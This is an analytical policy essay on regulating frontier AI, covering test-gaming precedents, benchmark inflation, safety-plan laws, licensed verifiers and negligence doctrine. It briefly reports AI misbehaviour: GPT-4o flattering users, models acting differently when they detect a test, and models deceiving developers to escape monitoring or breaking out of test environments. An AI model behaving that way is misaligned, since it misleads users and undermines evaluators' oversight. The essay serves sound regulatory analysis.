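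Whether a firm has cheated depends partly on how the law defines cheating. The US rules define prohibited devices by their effect, which is to make pollution controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. In July 2026, a judge at London's High Court adopted a narrower definition in a case against five carmakers, holding that a prohibited device must have the purpose of making the controls work differently when it senses the test. According to the High Court (2026), the claimants alleged 40 prohibited devices but said that only about seven recognised the test. The others were settings that worked well in the test and less well outside it.

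The judge rejected most of the main allegations. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the motorists' lawyers called her reading of the definition significantly narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe. But the definition may not have decided the case. Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* quotes the judge as saying that most of the allegations would also have failed under an alternative meaning.

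### Air bags and medicine bottles

American carmakers designed their early air bags to pass a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man. The bags protected many people of that size, but they inflated with a force meant for a large body and killed children and small adults in the front seats in otherwise minor crashes. The US road-safety regulator attributed more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to inflating front air bags. Nothing here suggests that the carmakers acted in bad faith, since they met the standard they had. Regulators learned of the fault from the deaths and then required tests with dummies of several sizes.

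US regulators wanted medicines and dangerous household products to come in containers that small children could not open. The child-resistant caps that passed the test were also hard for many adults to open, and some adults then left the bottle open. An open bottle of aspirin is more dangerous than one with an ordinary cap, so the caps increased the risk in those homes.

The cap test measured whether children could open a closed bottle, but the harm depended on whether adults closed it. Years later, in 1995, the Consumer Product Safety Commission corrected this by changing the panel of adults who try out each package. Now at least 80% of the young children tested must fail to open the package within ten minutes, and 90% of the adults tested, aged 50 to 70, must be able to open it and close it properly.

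### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Early estimates put the number of leaky homes built under New Zealand's 1991 performance-based rules at up to 18,000. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites later estimates of between 22,000 and 89,000 homes and a total liability of NZ$11.3 billion. Builders had adopted a Mediterranean style with continuous outer cladding and left no cavity behind it for water to drain away. For separate reasons, they had also started to use untreated timber. Each change removed one defence against damp. Nobody tested the combination in a wet climate, and the timber frames of many houses rotted.

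Symptoms appeared in the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national crisis only around 2002, when the New Zealand Herald began a series of about two dozen articles on it. In 2004 the government rewrote the Building Act to make it more prescriptive.

That response fits the view that the standard was at fault. The 1991 rules gave little detail on keeping water out, so a list of approved methods might have prevented the damage. May instead blames weak accountability. Similar claddings leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the codes were more prescriptive. Vancouver stopped builders from using them until the code was updated, and American homeowners sued the manufacturers. In New Zealand, the Act specified no inspections during construction, and a developer could choose a lenient council or a private certifier. By the time owners sued, many of the builders' companies no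 longer existed, and local councils bore most of the cost.

May's explanation is more convincing, because the same fault occurred under both kinds of rule and only one country let it grow for years. But the two explanations overlap, because an inspector cannot enforce a standard that is too vague to check, and this one was vague about damp. Zuccollo and Hensen also question whether the reform did more harm than good. They cite a rough calculation by the economist Brent Layton that the net cost, valued in 1991, was about NZ$1.4 billion. A productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset a cost of that size, but nobody has shown that the gain occurred.

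### What AI companies do with their scores

Few AI tests have legal force yet, but high scores attract customers and investors, and that has been enough to change what companies do. In April 2025 Meta advertised the high rank of its new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, on LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The version that ranked second was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The version people could download ranked around 32nd when the site's operators added it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so this case is closer to the truck engines than to Volkswagen. The operators said that Meta should have been clearer, and they changed their policy.

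*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, found that LMArena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta before the Llama 4 release. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and defended testing before release as useful to developers and users.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody improves the model. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of about ten points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. A regulator that saw only this published score would think the model was safer than it is.

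Public benchmarks have a different weakness, because their answers can end up in the training data. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in public software projects. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models only a description of each bug, without the code, and asked which file contained it. They answered correctly up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark, which suggests that they partly remembered the projects. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the published fixes. Because the answers were on the open internet, these findings don't prove that any company trained on them deliberately, which makes tuning to the benchmark hard to punish.

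Companies also choose which measurements to publish. For example, to show that Claude gave up-to-date election information, Anthropic reported how often it searched the web rather than how often its answers were right. Such figures may be accurate, but readers cannot know what else the company measured but did not publish.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI said that the new training had given weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and that the update had done well in both its standard tests and its trials with users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery to weigh against the good results.

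### Countermeasures and their costs

A regulator could keep its test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. But the questions are hard to keep secret. Testing a model on the developer's own servers gives the developer the questions, so the regulator would have to replace them regularly. A developer that funds a test may also get access to it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and had access to most of them, which many people learned only after the company had announced a record score. Outsiders also can't check a secret test for mistakes, though the regulator could publish each batch of questions after retiring it. And secrecy would not have stopped Volkswagen, whose software could recognise a test from its conditions without knowing its contents.

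Testing products in use is a better defence against that kind of deception, but it is less precise, because road conditions vary and the regulator has to allow for them. An allowance of 1.5 times the limit lets a maker sell engines that pollute 50% more than the limit they were certified to meet. For AI, checking real conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, and it cannot prevent the first failure.

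Measuring several things counters tunnel vision, as the two panels for medicine caps do. The drafter should set a separate minimum for each measure, since a combined score would let a developer offset a dangerous weakness with a strength elsewhere. But each added test gives a good product another chance to fail by accident. A safe model with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 77% chance of passing all five. Adding tests also can't cover a danger that nobody has imagined. GPT-4o's testers could report only a vague unease, so a regulator should give testers some time to explore without a script and require developers to respond to what the testers report.

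To deter cheating, a penalty has to exceed what the firm gains by it. The truck-engine makers paid $83.4 million in penalties, or about $64 per engine. EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement* puts their total spending under the settlement at more than $1 billion, or roughly $770 per engine. The EPA later estimated that bringing such an engine down to the stricter limit would cost $3,620 in extra fuel over its life, so the makers' customers gained a good deal from dirty engines. Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each American car. A penalty that large is more likely to deter cheating, although a firm that expects never to be caught may ignore any penalty.

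A law against tuning to the test must also leave developers free to improve. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests will raise its score on a refusal test, and that is what the regulator wants. The offence should therefore be a gap between the test and ordinary use. The wording (invented here) might be:

> A developer shall not offer the public a version of a model that is materially less safe in ordinary use than the version it submitted for testing, unless the regulator has approved the difference.

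This follows the American approach to engines, which is based on effects and requires makers to disclose any device that changes emissions on the road. A definition based on purpose, like the High Court's, would suit AI poorly, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test even if nobody at the company intended it to. The drawback of the broader definition is that it also covers honest developers. A fair compromise would be to order any developer to correct the difference in behaviour, and to fine only those that hid it or should have found it.

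Outside testers needed only two cars and a modest budget to catch Volkswagen cheating. Testing a public chatbot is even cheaper, but a test of dangerous abilities may require a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply and an outsider might leak. Independence also depends on who chooses the tester. New Zealand's property developers could shop around for a certifier, and standards fell as a result. A regulator could avoid this by assigning testers to AI developers and charging a fixed fee, so that strict testers would not lose business to lenient ones.

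## Requiring a safety plan instead of a technique or a result

A legislature that cannot name a safe technique, and does not trust any test to catch an unsafe model, can require each developer to study its own risks, write a plan for handling them, and follow it. Most legislatures that have acted on frontier AI have chosen this kind of management duty. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and the leading proposals in the US Congress start from the same idea.

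Someone still has to judge whether each plan is any good, but the laws either don't provide for that or give the job to people who have no agreed way of doing it.

### Why let the developer write the plan

Coglianese and Crum compare fixed rules to guardrails and management duties to a leash. Guardrails can be built only where the route is known, and people constantly find new uses for general-purpose AI. Management duties can adapt to those uses, as a leash moves with a dog, but they protect people only if someone oversees the AI.

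Under the proposed duty, a developer would document what its system is for and how it might fail or hurt people. It would choose procedures to reduce those risks, check whether they work and correct them if they don't. The law could also require particular steps, such as having people attack the model during training, and could give regulators access to the records.

A safety plan, unlike a fixed rule, can change as fast as the technology. The duty to plan can also lead a firm to find dangers that a rule would miss. Coglianese and Crum point out that a ban on using race as a variable may achieve little, because a model can infer race from postcodes. A developer required to look for discrimination might find that link.

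The proposal would keep precise rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis helpline to a user who asks how to harm themselves. A firm with a bad record could face a stricter duty, up to needing the regulator to approve its safety plan.

One of Coglianese and Crum's examples is a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. An experimental self-driving car detected a woman crossing a dark street 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software never correctly identified her, and the person monitoring the car was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. That is plausible, though easier to see in hindsight. Any reviewer would know that cars encounter pedestrians in the dark, but someone reviewing a plan for a frontier model has far fewer familiar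 hazards to check it against.

### Evidence from toxic chemicals and fruit juice

Coglianese and Crum cite two studies in which management duties seem to have worked. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that toxic air pollution fell in US states that made factories plan how to prevent it. Travis Minor and Matt Parrett found in 2017 that fewer people fell ill from contaminated food after US regulators required juice makers to write food-safety plans.

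These results are encouraging, but both industries already knew a lot about what to do. A factory can use less of a toxic solvent or repair a leaking tank, and people have known since the 19th century that heat kills germs. The plans probably worked by making firms apply this knowledge to their own buildings. The juice rule also required processors to cut the number of dangerous germs 100,000-fold, so some of the benefit may have come from a performance standard. In both cases, people could also check whether the plans were working by counting pounds of chemicals or sick people.

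Requiring a safety plan should do the most good where firms already have useful knowledge but neglect it. In AI, this is truer of ordinary security than of controlling a model's aims. The requirement can push a developer to do research, but it can't ensure that the research succeeds.

Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, some firms will produce their analyses "only in the most pro forma manner". An AI developer might copy last year's risk assessment, change the name of the model and finish the document a week after choosing the release date. The document would still have every required heading, so an inspector who checked only the headings would pass it. Language models make this easier, because the tools that Ohm expects to cut the cost of compliance can also write 200 pages of plausible risk analysis in an afternoon.

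To catch this, an inspector has to compare the plan with the firm's decisions, for example by checking whether a test result ever delayed a release or led the firm to add a safeguard it hadn't planned. This takes time. Canada's pipeline regulator found that an audit can take nearly a year, and at that pace an AI developer might release several new models before the auditor finished with the first.

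### The three state laws

California passed SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), it became law on 29 September 2025. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and calls its approach "very light-touch".

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, addresses "foreseeable and material" catastrophic risks. It puts extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Mayer Brown, 2025). These large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework.

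Developers also have to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), large developers must use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe any part outsiders played. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the public can report them too.

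Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The state can penalize a company for failing to publish a required document, making false statements about risk, or not following its own framework. The last provision makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable, although the company still decides how much to promise.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a few differences among the three states' laws. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Those two states can also fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. Only Illinois requires large developers to have an independent audit. SB 315 was awaiting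 signature when the comparison came out, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three are now law.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. The state laws mostly count an event only if it caused harm, such as an injury or property loss, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If a model breaks out of its test environment without deceiving or hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it. Regulators would then hear little about near misses, which are the best evidence they are likely to get about future accidents.

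### The federal bills and the White House Accord

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its duties resemble those the states impose, but it would also count some events that hurt nobody as incidents. Every large developer would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", a private body that would check the developer's compliance and judge whether its precautions were adequate. The first check would be within a year and later ones every six months.

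The draft would also have blocked states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but said it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed the part on state laws.

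The same sponsors' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, splits the verifier's two jobs by company size. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. Only a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would need a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough, according to Rep. Trahan's office. A company with $3 billion in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending would need an audit but not a verifier, even if its model were as dangerous as a larger company's.

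A third bill, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline, which three representatives from both parties released on 19 November 2026, with the text to follow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The bill would let states adopt stronger protections. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments, and because the session ends in January, they will probably have to introduce the bill in the next Congress.

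Six companies have made similar promises without a law requiring them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House Accord of 29 September calls for controls that monitor what models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee everyone. President Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. It creates no legal duties, although the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

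According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to have an internal team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each will also set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a first board review by the same date. The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and they have no deadline for finishing.

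| Law or proposal | What the plan must contain | Who judges whether it is adequate | Audit | Incident reports | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (enacted) | Risk thresholds, safeguards, security of weights, governance, internal use | Nobody | None required | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | No special power |
| New York RAISE Act (enacted) | Much the same | Nobody | None required | 72 hours | No special power |
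| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Much the same | No set standard | Independent third party | 72 hours | No special power |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Much the same | Licensed verifier | By the same verifier | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Attorneys general may seek an injunction |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | Much the same, plus federal minimum requirements | Licensed verifier, for the largest developers | Yearly, for large developers | Required, including risks from internal use | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce |
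| SAFE AI Act (outline) | A safety framework | Bill text to follow | Outside check of developers' work | Required | Emergency power |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Controls and standards that each company sets | External auditor assesses whether controls work | No date for completion | Not among the four commitments | None |

The government has also sought incident reports through the White House task force, which told AI companies in October to submit them (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

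### Following a plan and having a good one

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to ask each new model 100 hazardous biology questions and to delay the release if the model answers more than 90 correctly. One model gets 85 right, and the developer releases it. An auditor checks the records and finds that the developer did what it promised. But the plan protected nobody if a model that gets 60 right can already guide a novice through making a pathogen.

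ARI distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its framework (compliance) and checking whether the framework is good enough (adequacy). An ordinary auditor can check compliance by examining records and conduct. Judging adequacy means answering the same question that makes prescriptive rules and performance standards hard to write. The state laws enforce compliance and leave adequacy to the developer.

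That still has some value, because developers have kept their voluntary commitments unevenly and a company now risks a penalty if it breaks one. Publication also lets researchers and rival companies compare frameworks and criticise the weak ones.

However, penalising a company for breaking its own plan gives it a reason to promise less. A company can break a framework with exact thresholds and deadlines in many ways, but it is almost impossible to violate one that only promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". The small size of the fine limits this effect, since $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large in California. Bad publicity probably gives companies a stronger reason to promise less, because journalists notice a broken promise more readily than one the company never made.

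A developer can also change its plan. If a new model is about to cross a threshold, the developer can raise the threshold, as long as it publishes the change in time. ARI regard this freedom to rewrite commitments as the central weakness of self-regulation.

In September, ARI (2026) joined groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen in asking Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The companies have accepted plans, auditors and board oversight, but under the Accord they write the standards themselves. A respectable argument for this is that they know their models best, and that an official standard based on today's weak evidence could lock the wrong practice into law. But this arrangement leaves the public relying on the judgement of companies that lose money by being strict.

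### Federal minimum requirements

The FRONTIER Act would give a new official in the Department of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. These requirements could concern either how a developer works or how well its safeguards perform.

Requirements about how a developer works are feasible on that timetable. The official could require tests before release and after each major update, a named executive to approve the results, and a threshold for each listed danger. ARI would also make developers explain why their chosen tests are sufficient. That seems worth copying, because outsiders can then challenge the explanation. If a company relies on multiple-choice questions, a critic can point to the laboratory trial in which models that did well on such questions gave novices no clear advantage, and ask what the scores mean.

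Still, a company could meet all these requirements with a threshold far too high. To prevent that, the official would have to say how high a threshold may be or how often a safeguard may fail. Such a limit would be a performance standard inside a management duty, and it would need the same evidence as any other performance standard. That evidence may exist for misuse filters, but the official would not have it for a model's own aims within 180 days.

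### A floor that never falls

To prevent backsliding, ARI proposes federal standards that the regulator would review on a fixed cycle and could raise but not lower. The standards would cover five areas, including biological and similar weapons, hacking, and loss of control. The regulator would consider what developers already do but could require more. If one company showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next cycle.

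A floor like this would stop one company from weakening its safeguards under commercial pressure and the others from following. It suits well-understood measures, such as encrypting stored weights or reporting thefts, that nobody is likely to regret requiring permanently.

A rule that safety margins may never fall is riskier for measures that might turn out to be useless. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement after an advance in safety, provided the public's margin of safety never drops below its previous level. To use that exception, the regulator would need to measure the margin. In 2010, a regulator who wanted to abolish forced password changes could not easily have proved that users would be equally safe without them, because researchers had no accounts exempt from the policy for comparison. Under such a rule, the bad advice might have lasted even longer than it did.

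The floor could also discourage developers from demonstrating better safeguards, since they might then be required to keep using them. Or a leading developer might demonstrate an expensive safeguard because it expects its rivals to struggle with the cost if the law required it. To decide whether a demonstrated safeguard should become law, the regulator would need to know how much protection it adds.

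### Licensed verifiers

The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act would have licensed private verifiers judge whether developers' precautions are adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to give their verifier unredacted records at any time, and the verifier would compare their precautions with the bill's general benchmark for acceptable risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

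The case for verifiers starts from the lack of good tests. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the government shouldn't simply run the tests itself because they "don't exist yet". The best independent testing now comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access developers grant them. If the law made large developers buy assessments, the field would attract money and talented people.

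The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) starts from much the same facts and reaches a more cautious conclusion. It objects that the audits and evaluations of severe risk in a proposed federal blueprint rely on methods that do not exist, so the listed duties have to be done in order and the first steps are missing. The disagreement is over whether methods or customers should come first. Customers would probably help most with tests of filters and hacking, where verifiers can find out later if they were wrong.

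Until better methods exist, verifiers still have to issue reports, and a report that calls a framework adequate may reassure the public more than the evidence justifies. The Great American AI Act draft partly addressed this by requiring verifiers to describe their methods and the limits of each assessment. A drafter could go further and let verifiers conclude that nobody can tell whether a framework is adequate, perhaps also requiring the developer to pay for research into the unanswered question. Without that option, a verifier that wants to keep its client has a strong incentive to pass a framework it has doubts about.

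The other problem is keeping verifiers independent of the developers they assess. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the White House Accord has a giant loophole because it doesn't answer "who audits the AI auditors". Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from an accreditation rule, but the question is fair. ARI proposes passing all fees through a fund that the regulator runs, limiting how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer, and rotating verifiers regularly. Eventually each developer would have two verifiers for each area of risk, one it chooses and one the government assigns.

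These precautions would make verifiers more honest, but not better informed. ARI would have the regulator review any sharp disagreement between two verifiers about a framework, but the review might find that both did careful work with tests of unknown value. Agreement would also be weak evidence if both had used the same public benchmarks. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but the nearest equivalent for AI is the developer's own framework.

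ARI find no healthy market for verifiers today, so they would have government examiners do all the work at first. Private verifiers could later take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would always decide whether a plan is adequate. Government examiners don't need to win clients, and voters can hold their superiors responsible for a bad decision. ARI expect the government to lack capacity rather than competence, which seems optimistic except on hacking, where the American and British institutes have already shown their ability. Officials have no better way than private verifiers to find out what a model would do with real power.

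### When nobody can settle the question

Some disputes about whether a safeguard is adequate will last for years, so a law has to specify what happens in the meantime. ARI propose that the developer halt further development or deployment while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. This gives the developer a strong reason to produce evidence. But if the evidence can't exist yet, one stubborn examiner could stop a harmless model indefinitely, so the law would need a deadline and an official with the authority to decide.

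The FRONTIER Act has the opposite default, letting a developer carry on unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day. These powers are serious but of little use against a merely weak framework, because a model can be badly protected for years without posing an imminent danger.

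Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would put still more of the burden on the government. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, and that officials could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. This criticism is partly persuasive, since the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June without a new law. Anthropic said that it would rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

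A court hearing protects developers from arbitrary officials, which matters to a company that has already had its models restricted. But if nobody knows whether a safeguard works, the judge would have to rule against the side with the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft doesn't put that burden on the developer, so the developer would win.

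## How a court decides what care was reasonable

In an ordinary negligence case, the burden of proof falls on the victim, as it would on the government under Anthropic's draft bill. The victim has to show that the developer took too little care. Victims can sue without a new law because everyone in the US already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*).

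A court decides what this open-ended duty requires only after something has gone wrong. The judge usually decides whether the developer owed the victim a duty, and a jury decides whether the developer met it. Jurors don't normally give reasons, so other developers may learn that a company lost but not which precaution would have satisfied the jury.

### The Hand formula

In 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo. The attendant, who could have called for help, had been ashore for 21 hours. In deciding the case, United States v. Carroll Towing, in 1947, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Under his test, omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists usually restate the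 test to say that a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a developer skips a $20 million test and its model then causes $1 billion of harm. If the test would have cut the chance of that harm by 2.5 percentage points, it would have prevented an expected $25 million of harm, more than the test's price, so the developer was negligent. With a cut of only 0.5 points, the expected saving would have been $5 million, and the developer was not negligent. The verdict depends on whether the reduction is above or below two percentage points, which nobody knows.

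Settling this with more data would take decades. Suppose the test cuts the chance of a billion-dollar disaster from 3% per release to 0.5%. To show statistically that the test makes a difference, researchers would need to compare roughly 430 releases that had it with 430 that didn't. At 20 releases a year, this would take 43 years, and about 15 of the releases would end in disaster.

Hand acknowledged this problem in a 1949 case, where he wrote that people could in theory estimate the probability from statistics, but that the statistics were never available. He used no figures in the barge case, and concluded that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

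The formula is still useful for cheap precautions. A $100,000 access log for model weights is worth having if it cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss by at least one hundredth of a percentage point, and a jury can believe it does so without knowing the exact reduction. The formula also applies to one precaution at a time, so it would require the cheap filter, which a developer could leave out under the FRONTIER Act's comparison of total benefits and total risks.

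A victim may still lose when the formula clearly shows negligence, because they must also show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose the possible harm is $10 billion and the $20 million test would cut its chance from 3% to 2.5%. The test would reduce the expected harm by $50 million, so skipping it is negligent. But it would have prevented only one such disaster in six, so no victim could show that it would probably have prevented theirs, and the developer would pay nothing.

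Hindsight can make jurors more likely to find a developer negligent. They should judge the developer by what it knew or should have known at the time, but they already know that the disaster happened. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about three-quarters of the people who considered a flood risk in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify a precaution. Most people in another group, who were told that the flood had happened, thought the city was negligent for not taking that precaution.

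### What other firms do

Courts rarely have the figures, so they look for other evidence of what care was reasonable, often starting with what other firms in the industry do. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence.

Following an industry's usual practices is a weaker defence because of a 1932 appeal court decision about two tugs. In March 1928 the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Masters of other tugs nearby had received the forecast and taken shelter. The owners argued that tug companies did not usually supply radios. Hand, writing for the court, held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans,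 Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the reasoning rested on the low cost of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo.

Industry custom is useful evidence of reasonable care when many firms have tried different precautions for years and settled on the ones that work. Frontier AI has only a few firms and a few years of experience. If three of five developers run a classifier, the other two can argue that there is no settled practice. If one of the three then drops it, only a minority of developers still use it, even though it works as well as before.

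The rule from The T.J. Hooper would let a judge ignore a careless custom, but only if someone can point to a better precaution. In that case the precaution was a radio, and everyone could see what it did and what it cost. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a developer that kept no record of who copied its weights, even if no other developer kept one. The rule is harder to apply to controlling a model's own aims, because there is no precaution whose effect and cost are as clear.

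Custom can also form quickly in a small industry. Once the six companies in the White House Accord have hired their external auditors, another frontier developer without one would find it hard to argue that auditing is unusual. But the practice may become standard before anyone knows whether the audits detect problems.

### What experts accept

English courts give more weight to expert opinion when the defendant has a special skill. In Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down, and doctors disagreed about whether to do either. The jury found for the hospital after the judge told them that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

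In Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited how far judges must defer to expert opinion. The case was about whether a doctor should have put a breathing tube into a two-year-old boy. The Lords held that a judge may reject an expert opinion that has no logical basis, for instance because the expert never weighed the risks against the benefits. They expected this to be rare, and they accepted the defence's experts in that case.

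English courts have applied the Bolam test to skilled work outside medicine, so a developer could ask for it too. The test would heavily favour developers, because disagreement among experts protects the defendant, and experts on AI safety disagree about which risks matter and how to reduce them. A developer could probably find a respectable group of researchers to support almost any choice, and many of those researchers would work for developers. AI also has no licensing body to decide who counts as a responsible expert.

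Bolitho would help somewhat, because a judge can recognise poor reasoning without knowing the right answer. If a developer's expert said that a model could not help novices make a weapon because it refused single hazardous requests, a judge could ask why nobody tried longer conversations. But two careful experts can still reach opposite conclusions from the same limited evidence, in which case the developer wins.

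### Whether a safer design existed

If a court classes the AI system as a product, the victim can claim that its design was defective. Courts in many US states then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. This test appears in the third Restatement of Torts (1998), the American Law Institute's influential summary of product liability law. The test is close to negligence because it also compares the cost of a design change with the harm the change would have prevented, even though lawyers often call product liability strict.

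The alternative design must have been feasible when the company supplied the product, but it needn't have been in common use. This helps victims when the missing feature is simple. A lawyer can show the jury a chatbot that checks users' ages or gives a crisis helpline, and ask why the defendant's chatbot didn't. The small number of firms matters less here than it does for industry custom, because one working example may be enough.

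Proposing an alternative to the model itself is much harder. National Law Review points out that traditional defect analysis often requires a more detailed understanding of why a generative model produced a particular output than anyone has. A victim would have to show that different training would have avoided the harm and left the model about as useful. Only a company that can train such a model could test this properly.

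A victim would need evidence like Moonshot's comparison of models trained with and without cyberattack material, but such evidence might achieve little, since cutting the material left most of the model's hacking ability intact. If another developer released a model without making such cuts and someone used it in an attack, the victim could show that a safer design existed, but the attack would probably have worked anyway.

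Developers also keep improving their safeguards after an accident. In US federal courts, a victim generally can't use a later improvement to prove negligence or a design defect, because allowing this would discourage companies from making improvements. If the developer disputes that the improvement was feasible, the victim can use it to show that it was.

Some states handle missing evidence differently. In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a victim shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The manufacturer may therefore lose if nobody knows whether a safer design was possible. This could matter a great deal for AI because California courts have grouped several product liability suits against OpenAI.

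Under Barker, a victim can also win by showing that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A jury can decide this without evidence about other designs. But people have had little time to form expectations about AI agents, so a developer can't easily predict what a jury will decide.

### Published technical frameworks

A court can also compare a developer's conduct with a published framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, but Kierans and colleagues argue that it may already carry legal weight in the US, because negligence depends on reasonable practice and a framework is evidence of what that is. This seems right, though it is a prediction about what courts will do.

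NIST's framework mostly covers how organisations should manage risk, for example by assigning responsibility and by measuring and documenting risks. If a developer released a model without assessing its risks, a victim's lawyer could use the framework to help prove that the developer managed risk poorly. If the developer did assess the risks but released the model with a weak filter, the framework would be much less help in proving that the filter was inadequate, because it gives no failure rate to compare the filter with.

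Kierans and colleagues want the next version to require developers to document how and why they traded risks against other aims. In court, these records could partly make up for the missing statistics. If a developer had estimated the benefit of a $20 million test at $25 million but skipped it to meet a launch date, it would have been careless by its own estimate, and the jury would not need the true figure.

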